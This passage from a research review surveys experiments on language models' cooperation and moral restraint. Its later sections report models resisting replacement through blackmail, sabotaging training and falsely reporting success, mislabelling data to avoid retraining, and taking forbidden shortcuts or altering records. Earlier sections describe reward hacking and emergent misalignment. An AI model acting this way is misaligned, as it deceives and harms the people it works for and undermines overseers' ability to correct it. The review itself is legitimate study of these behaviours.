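| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 95%, 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 97%, 100% |
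| Qwen3-30B | 50%, 10% | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% | 100%, 59% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-30B stopped cooperating altogether in two games, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation hardly changed in the same two.

In the last column, one player has taken 30 points from another, and the model can spend 6 points to take 30 from the thief. In three of the five pairs, the model was less willing to do this with reasoning. When the model's own partner gave nothing back, it punished less often with reasoning in all five pairs. In the ultimatum game, reasoning raised the lowest offer a model would accept in two pairs and lowered it in three.

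Option A was the cooperative or punishing choice in every game with two options, which is a weakness in the design. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials, so it may partly have been choosing whichever option came first. Position can't explain all the results, since GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 times in 100 when it could punish a partner who had cheated it.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four, with different mixtures of GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds. Full cooperation would have gained a group 4,000 points. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 on average, and groups of only o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, as people do when others don't match their contributions. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50 per cent.

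### Quick giving in people

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who had people play a public goods game. Those who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait. Rand and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to be generous and that calculation then suppresses it.

Later studies gave mixed results, and one found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. In 2017, 21 laboratories jointly repeated the main test. About two-thirds of the people under time pressure failed to answer within the ten-second limit. Among participants who kept to the time limits, quick deciders gave about 10 percentage points more than slow deciders. When the analysis included everyone, the difference nearly vanished, to −0.4 points. Those who answered in time may have been more generous to begin with, or may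 have understood the game less well.

The human effect is therefore too doubtful to support the conclusion that models inherited it. GPT-4o's drop from 96 to 33 per cent is also far larger than any effect of time pressure on people.

### Choosing a group that can punish

Fehr and Gächter's students gave far more when other players could punish them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose whether other players could punish them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each copy joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members couldn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it. In the group with sanctions, each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each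 token spent on a punishment removed three.

Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special training in reasoning, contributed 93.5 per cent of its tokens and almost always chose the group with sanctions. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed about 92 per cent. Three other models without such training contributed between 69 and 74 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning models, from its o1 and o3 series, contributed between 27 and 63 per cent.

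However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings. It gave 46 per cent on low, 55 per cent on medium and 63 per cent on high, although the last figure comes from a single run.

People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas all the models rewarded more often than they punished, and Llama-3.3-70B hardly punished at all. A group that only rewards its members may have little defence against one who doesn't care about rewards.

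The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the reasons the models gave for their contributions. The benefits of cooperation appeared in 91.5 per cent of explanations from the most cooperative models, compared with 28.1 per cent from models whose cooperation collapsed. Moral considerations appeared in only 1.0 and 1.5 per cent of the two groups' explanations.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote in one round that contributing everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a full group of seven, a player gets back only 0.23 of each token contributed, so contributing lowers the player's payoff unless rewards from other players make up the loss. Llama did mention rewards, but its main argument was wrong. The o1-mini model correctly wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff in a group without sanctions. Both models gave their own earnings as a reason, so in this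 pair of examples reasoning seems to have corrected a mistake about money rather than overcome a scruple.

### Sharing a lake

GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether models would leave enough of a shared resource for later. In one version, five copies of a model fish the same lake each month, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. The copies can talk between catches. If they take too many fish, the stock collapses and the fishing ends.

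Most models destroyed the stock, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the smaller models as failing despite good intentions. Models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody took as much as they did. When Pedro Curvo and colleagues reran the simulation in 2025, large models could preserve the stock with or without this prompt, while small ones failed without it.

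In GovSim's fishing game, even a selfish player will limit its catch if it thinks far enough ahead, because overfishing ruins its own later catches. Better reasoning should therefore help preserve the fish, whereas in a one-round public goods game it only makes clearer that contributing lowers a player's own payoff. The failures in GovSim look more like poor forecasting than greed, and they come from models now more than two years old.

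### Hiding the game

Models are trained on a great deal of text about these games, so they may treat them as textbook exercises with a known answer. Cook and colleagues tested this by disguising the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a discount to an institutional buyer, and if the buyer declines, the trader sells at full price. The payoffs are the same as in the original game, but the models' offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

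Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly by keeping models from drawing on what they know about the original game. But it also removes the reason to share, since hardly anyone feels obliged to give money to a financial institution. A better disguise would hide the game but keep the recipient a person who needs the money.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), three fairly large models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. All three cooperated every time when they had to name a move immediately, but mostly defected when they reasoned step by step. Replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels also ended the perfect cooperation, even without reasoning, whereas removing the game's name and rescaling the payoffs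 did not.

The researchers also looked inside a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which usually defected. Its internal activity favoured defection through about three-quarters of its layers, shifted to 95 per cent in favour of cooperation near the end, and dropped to 39 per cent at the last layer. They could push the model towards either move by adjusting one pattern in this activity. They describe the tendency to cooperate as a circuit that the word "Defect" triggers. If a model avoids betraying its partner only when betrayal is labelled "Defect", it has inherited very little restraint.

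Li and Shirado's options had neutral names, so the names can't explain why GPT-4o contributed so readily. However, their prompts did describe giving points to a partner or contributing to a group project. Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters and shuffled their order. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, cooperated in only 12.8 per cent of Affonso's opening rounds. Llama-3.3-70B, which gave its tokens generously in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, cooperated 19.9 per cent of the time. The games differ in other ways too, but neither model seems to have a stable level of generosity.

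The story around a game doesn't always change behaviour so much. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented their game as a community project, Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as before. Near-zero contributions fell from 69 to 46 per cent of o1-mini's choices in a single run, but it still cooperated far less than Llama.

### Reasoning or the training behind it

Affonso's results suggest that reasoning does not by itself make models cooperate less. Switching it on changed cooperation very little in two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without thinking and 39.3 per cent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result.

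Differences between developers and generations were much larger. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Affonso attributes such differences mainly to post-training. That is plausible, but the companies also changed other things between generations, and outsiders cannot separate the causes.

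Training can't fully explain how much models share, because GPT-4o gave far less when only the prompt changed. Phi 4's results also depended on the prompt. When Cook and colleagues addressed the models directly as players, the ordinary version offered about 54 per cent of the pot. A version trained for reasoning offered about 36 per cent, and another that had received additional training with rewards offered about 34 per cent. When the prompt told the models to play a character called Player A, all three offered about 45 per cent.

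Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning methods carry over habits from contests such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) offers some support. In its tasks, agents lost nothing by helping each other, but some models still withheld help and wrote about leverage and bargaining in their private reasoning. They had no selfish reason to do this and seem to have applied a script for hard bargaining in a situation that didn't call for it.

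In other studies, reasoning made models more responsive to their situation, sometimes in ways that increased cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a game in which cooperating is always the best choice for each player. Three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, cooperated every time, while models without reasoning did not. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models defected against partners who tried to exploit them and cooperated with generous ones, while an ordinary Llama model tended to cooperate more with the exploiters.

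Cooperation can also collapse without written reasoning. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when shown one earlier round and 25 per cent when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 100 per cent of the time in both cases.

The best reading of these results is that reasoning brings a model's choices closer to whatever goal it has adopted for the game. If the model assumes it should collect as many points as possible, reasoning will make it share less when sharing loses points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a model can reason and still cooperate.

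### The last round

The final round of a repeated game shows what a model does once its partner can't retaliate. People cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of ninth rounds and never in the tenth and final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of tenth rounds, about as often as in the ninth.

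Affonso notes that Claude may not have applied the argument for defecting at the end. The three reasoning models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* also differed in how they behaved in the last round. Their explanations often included accurate calculations of what each choice would earn, so arithmetic errors probably don't account for the differences.

Giving up points is a weak test of restraint, because a model can't spend them. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, add that a model may give because it cares about the recipient, because it expects something back, or because the recipient will use the gift for a goal they share. They propose varying whether the recipient will learn of the gift, much as Koch and Normann did with their posted coins. If a model gives just as much when the recipient will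 never know, it probably isn't giving to earn a favour. Researchers can also set the recipient's interests against the model's own. A model that helps a copy of itself only because they share a goal should then stop, while one that cares about the copy should continue.

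## Training experiments on moral restraint

Some researchers have studied what makes a model more or less scrupulous by changing a single part of its training and measuring its behavior before and after.

Suppose a developer rewards an AI accountant for inventing receipts. The model might lose only its scruple about this, in which case the damage should stay close to the rewarded act. Or it might become a different sort of character, a crook who also lies about unrelated things. It should then show faults that the training never rewarded, and these should be faults that tend to occur together in people. Other training might give the model scruples it didn't originally have.

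### Rewarding a model for cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model can write a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in coding environments that rewarded such tricks. Before and after the training, they gave it new programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 3 per cent of them before the training and 38 per cent afterwards.

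Cheating rose only slightly on other tasks, namely repairs to larger programs and short pieces of writing, such as a thank-you note for a grader that counts grateful phrases. The model showed almost no general malice before or after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise reports that models that had learned to cheat also cheated on harder programming problems, but less often than on easier ones, perhaps because hard problems are also harder to cheat on.

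Learning to cheat can change a model's wider conduct, though it doesn't always do so. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported broad misalignment in a model that had learned to reward hack in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training companies use for the models they sell.

### From bad code to bad character

MacDiarmid's result is a case of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first described in 2025. They trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then produced statements that humans should be enslaved and malicious advice on topics unrelated to code.

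Flaws in training code can make a model's answers less aligned, and extra training alone does not explain the effect. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on flawed code and another on secure code, then asked both open-ended questions. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 93.3, the copy trained on secure code 93.6, and the copy trained on flawed code 41.9.

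According to the persona selection model, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whatever character would have given it. Marks and colleagues point out that someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's program is unlikely to be a competent, ethical professional and more likely to be malicious. On this account, a model trained on such programs shifts towards malicious characters, including their views on subjects other than code.

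There is fairly direct evidence for this inside the models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 per cent after training on good advice. The harmful training strengthened patterns of internal activity, called features, that stand for manipulation, sarcasm and "uncensored" personas, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and being an assistant.

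They also switched on features in models trained only on good advice. One feature made 62 per cent of the answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B misaligned, far more than harmful training had. Another made the smaller Gemma 2 write "One world, one people, all worshipping me." Turning this feature down in misaligned copies of Gemma 2 cut their misalignment to about 1 per cent. Features picked at random had almost no effect.

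These characters seem to come from human writing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in an OpenAI model that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the features in their own study, and found stories about villains and domination.

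But training models on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. It did when they first had a language model rewrite the same material as questions and answers. Training an assistant on text about a villain seems to change it less than training it on answers in the villain's voice. This is hard to reconcile with *Story Imprinting*, whose stories about human characters did change assistants, though they were far more concentrated than ordinary web pages. Vetter and colleagues think either the question-and-answer form or the phrasing of machine-written text makes the difference.

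### Giving permission in the prompt

If misconduct spreads because of what it implies about the character, changing that implication should stop the spread. Two groups tested this in 2025 with a method called inoculation prompting. They trained the model on examples with an added instruction that asked for or described the bad behaviour, then tested it without the instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they began every training example by telling the model that it always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish in the examples, so training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

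They then trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, these models still wrote insecure code, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Training on a dataset in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes had not. Using the same instruction during training reduced this misalignment too.

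The instruction was protective because of its meaning, since a prompt of similar length and wording that didn't mention flaws in the code gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. The same approach worked less well with a character called Alice, who used capitals.

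Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cheating in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small base model entirely on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. They tried four instructions that asked for such programs, and with two of them the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently learned to write working code from dishonest examples without becoming much more dishonest. Unrelated instructions helped much less.

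Marks and colleagues explain the effect as permission. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it shows only that the assistant follows instructions, not that it is malicious. This explanation fits the instructions Wichers and colleagues used, but not "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which doesn't permit anything. That instruction makes the misconduct part of a role, which the model can drop when the instruction is removed. Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both cases. They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change.

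On any of these accounts, a model's rewards aren't enough to fully predict what it will become. The formula for training with a KL penalty gives the probability that a model will invent a receipt in the situation where the developer rewards it for doing so, but not how the same model will behave in a conversation about medicine. Inoculation changes that behaviour without changing the training answers. However, both groups trained models to copy examples instead of rewarding them for results, so their experiments don't show how well permission works when a model discovers cheating on its own.

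Inoculation is also fragile. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems, telling it to *behave* as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to *respond* as if it was correct. Tan and colleagues could still bring out misaligned answers in inoculated models with a prompt that mentioned only the kind of code they write. Permission may also have to accompany the bad behaviour during training. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny, in which training on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack.

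### Whether the old restraint is still there

A model that has switched characters might still be able to play the decent one, but recovering its decent behavior would be much harder if training had destroyed what it knew about decency.

The 2026 paper *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers had already found a pattern of activity that made the original model more honest. Adding this pattern to the misaligned model raised its score to between 75 and 79 per cent, depending on the method, which was higher than the original model's score without it, so the training had not removed the model's capacity for honesty. The patterns only partly reversed the rise in misaligned answers to open questions, which had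 gone from none to 41 per cent after training and fell to between 21 and 24 per cent.

Costa and Vicente found signs of real damage as well. They had models play 100 people and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 per cent of its answers. The share was 48 per cent for a version trained on secure code and 73 per cent for one trained on insecure code. The characters' answers had become much less moderate, even though the questions were about the characters' values and not the assistant's.

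The answers also became less consistent. Each model answered each question ten times as each character. In 109 of 3,000 cases, the GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave ratings at least four points apart, so the same character rated something almost irrelevant one time and vital another. The original model never did this, and the copy trained on secure code did it twice. A general loss of ability can't explain the change, because the model trained on insecure code made no mistakes in 300 attempts at a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

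Any narrow training causes some of this damage. Across four models, a measure of consistency fell by 75 per cent after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60 per cent after training on secure code. The experiments on emergent misalignment mostly show the model switching to another character that was already in its training text, while all its characters become somewhat less distinct. This loss of distinctness is a concern for anyone who hopes to switch the model back, because a decent character depends partly on nuance.

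### Winning customers, votes and attention

Insecure code and bad medical advice are artificial ways to corrupt a model, but a business could corrupt one simply by training it on whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different personalities voted for their favorite. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners. A second method also trained the model to predict what the voters thought of each version.

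The table shows the results of the second method. A trained model that is no better than the untrained version would win 50 per cent of contests between them.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Fault measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
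| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the models committed the same faults as people in these trades. In a pitch for a watch case, a model added a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description didn't mention, and in a post about a bombing, a model raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language in the election statements also increased, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

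El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, refers to Qwen on social media, where the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. More than 95 per cent of its posts still contained none. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so winning attention doesn't always require lying. In sales, Qwen became less honest but sold only slightly more.

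The simulated customers saw only the pitches and not the product descriptions, so an invented detail could win votes with no risk of being exposed. Real customers can discover that a watch case isn't silicone and return it. In a test with real people, who also judged only the text, pitches from the trained Llama model won 520 of 925 comparisons.

Qwen's disinformation rose by more than copying the winning posts can explain. Choosing the better of two posts can at most double the share that contain disinformation, from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent, but the simpler training method, which used only the winning posts and the reasoning behind them, raised it to 4.0 per cent. The model may have learned to favour vivid detail in general, whether or not it is true. This erosion of restraint resembles the familiar human habit of exaggerating to make a sale, and it is far milder than the switch that follows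 training on insecure code.

### Following values through training

Most of these studies compare a model at the start and end of training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, took measurements along the way, using a small moral conflict that everybody knows. A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to say something like "not amazing". Psychologists model the choice of a remark *u* as a sum of three concerns:

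$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The terms measure how well the remark conveys the speaker's actual opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be known for. The weights ω show how much each concern matters, and researchers can estimate them from a speaker's choices.

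Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights repeatedly while they trained a Qwen and a Llama model on feedback about good and bad answers. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that stressed harmlessness made both models give more weight to the listener's feelings than feedback that stressed truthfulness and following instructions did. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did at the start, and this difference remained whichever feedback the models received.

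The researchers take this as a sign that the base model and its pretraining matter more than later feedback. The inference is shaky because both models' makers had already post-trained them before the experiment, and that earlier post-training might explain the lasting difference. The training method made little difference to most of the weights, but the researchers trained each model for only one pass through the data. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025), however, found that different methods led to different values even when the feedback was identical.

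On a much larger scale, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what people did in psychology experiments, using nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Base models almost always predicted people better than the assistants built from them. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it is growing. In the Qwen family it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

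This finding doesn't mean that assistants have lost human morals. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning, where people make mistakes that developers train models to avoid, and avoiding those mistakes makes a model less human-like without making it less honest. The finding does weaken any argument that an assistant must have human limits because its base model predicts humans well. But the loss of human-likeness isn't inevitable, since further training on people's choices made a model called Centaur more human-like, even in experiments that weren't in its training data.

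### Restraint that training adds

Training can also make a model more scrupulous than its base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several fairly small models from scratch, varying only what the pretraining text contained about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced serious temptations and either gave in or behaved well.

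Each base model then played an AI assistant and chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, many of which involved deception or a chance to gain power. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The scenarios came in two sets, and the researchers wrote documents to match only the first.

| Pretraining text | Matching scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
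| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would produce the bad action half the time, so the models trained on ordinary text or stories of bad AI showed very little restraint. Training on stories of good AI greatly increased restraint, and the effect carried over to scenarios that no document covered. It also worked better than removing the bad examples. Tice and colleagues note that many of the good stories show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, so the training text includes both the temptation and the reasons for resisting it.

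The effect survived ordinary post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on stories of good conduct chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on stories of misconduct did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear early examples of misconduct may make misconduct easier for later training to remove.

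Choosing between two written options is much easier than resisting a real temptation. These models were too weak for realistic tasks, and their post-training didn't reward them for results. Tice and colleagues also found that good stories don't protect a model from emergent misalignment.

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether restraint added by training would persist under rewards that opposed it. Before rewarding gpt-oss-20b for cheating, they used documents, example answers and rewards to train some copies to follow a written constitution, with rules to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat at programming. Mixing questions about the constitution into the training, with rewards for good answers, did not reduce the cheating. But on the short written tasks, which were unlike anything in the cheating environments, the copies with a constitution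 still cheated only about half as often as the model without one.

The reasons given for the rules made little difference. Models gave way to about the same extent whether they were trained on a constitution that listed bare rules, one that said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, or one that derived them from loyalty to America. National loyalty is an odd reason not to cheat on a programming test, so a better reason might have more effect. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind a set of rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules.

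In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering certain harmful requests. Halfway through training, the original model answered 82 per cent of them harmfully, up from 8 per cent at the start. The models with a constitution had reached only 60 per cent by then, but they caught up by the end. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule can't explain the delay.

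The rule did show up in how the models justified themselves. The original model usually treated a harmful request as an ordinary problem to solve. It argued that its rules didn't apply before giving only 34 per cent of its harmful answers, while the models with a constitution did so before giving 92 per cent of theirs. One reasoned that helping with stolen credit cards was acceptable because nobody would be physically hurt, and another that a shiv, a home-made knife, was "just a small weapon".

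## Simulated jobs, businesses and wars: whether models stop at moral limits

Developers put far more work into the character of the models they sell than researchers do into these experimental copies. Researchers test whether finished models respect moral limits by giving them simulated jobs in which violating one would bring an obvious gain.

### Blackmail at the office

Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind in 2025. The model works as a company's email agent and reads messages implying that the company will soon replace it with a new AI system. Other messages show that the engineer responsible is having an affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

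Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Sluijs lists a much lower rate, 12 per cent, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a deliberately extreme version of the test, some models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

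The researchers designed the scenario so that only blackmail could prevent the replacement. The model could still have shown restraint by doing nothing.

Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The model may behave better when it thinks evaluators are watching, but the difference doesn't prove that its belief caused the blackmail. A model continuing the scenario as a thriller might be more likely both to call the situation real and to act like a character in the story.

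Lynch, Hughes and colleagues say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, including in its newer Claude models. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been in 2025, because developers now know what the temptation looks like and can train models to resist it.

### What a person would do

These rates compare models with one another, and they are hard to interpret without a rate for people. A researcher could give volunteers the same inbox and the same afternoon to act, but it is hard to decide what in a human life corresponds to a model being replaced.

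If being shut down is like losing a job, most people would presumably not resort to blackmail, and a blackmail rate of 96 per cent looks monstrous. If it is like death, many people would threaten to reveal an affair to save themselves, and few of their friends would blame them. A model that resorts to blackmail might therefore have copied human scruples quite faithfully, along with a fear of death that doesn't suit its situation.

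Volunteers would also know that the affair was fictional. People lie freely in card games, and they would probably blackmail more readily in an experiment than at work, where they could go to prison for it. The fairest comparison would therefore be with people playing the same text game, but we would learn more from it about how people play games than about how they behave in real offices.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

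In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used routine work instead of dramatic scenarios. They gave ten models seven computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or saving a training run before a cost limit ended it. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the results don't depend on interpreting what the models wrote.

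The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows the count for each condition, out of 210 runs. Some of these counts were calculated from the published totals and differences.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, and someone is watching | 6 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
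| Forbidden, and the official procedure can't succeed | 37 |
| Policy vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The headline rate includes 18 runs in which the model had permission to take the shortcut. Models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, about 2 per cent, when it was forbidden and the official procedure worked. The rate rose to almost 18 per cent when the official procedure was certain to fail. Telling the models that the task was critical had no visible effect. Neither did watching them, though with only four cases a fall would be hard to detect.

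The drop from 17 to 1 when the shortcut stopped being useful suggests that models took it because it helped with the job. That fits the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, but on a very small scale. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users.

Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, with rates of about 17 per cent each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. In one budget task, the service was still 500 credits short after making every approved saving. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

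The models that took shortcuts behaved much like employees under pressure. In 74 of the 83 cases confirmed by a review of the transcripts, the model tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the limits. Gemini Flash described one unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, a simple reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, even though the official route was still blocked. Giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck also reduced the number of shortcuts.

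### Helping with a fraud, or fighting it

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in more serious situations. In one, the model works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that investors don't know about. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors a misleading figure, drafted a reassuring answer when one of them questioned it, and replaced the line recording the payment with a vague entry about reserves. It stopped when Marcus asked it to rewrite old board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment.

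Each model went through this scenario 20 times. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Many models evidently went further when a boss made requests one small step at a time than when a procedure was blocked.

In another run, GPT-5.5 erred in the opposite direction. It worked out what Marcus had done, leaked details to the lawyer, and used Marcus's laptop to warn investors after he had told it to stop. A human assistant who did this might be a hero, but she would have checked that she was right, and a court could hold her responsible.

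Other models deceived people out of moral conviction. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would stop a model from reporting on its own inner states. It filled a key file with zeros, let the training finish, and reported success. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Most other models that interfered told the team what they had done.

A simpler experiment asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction, such as helping to maintain a system for surveillance of citizens. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that the correct label would help train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases. With the consequences reversed, it did so in 16.7 per cent. Adding an explicit option to decline reduced Mythos Preview's 85.6 per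 cent to 4.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7 per cent of cases.

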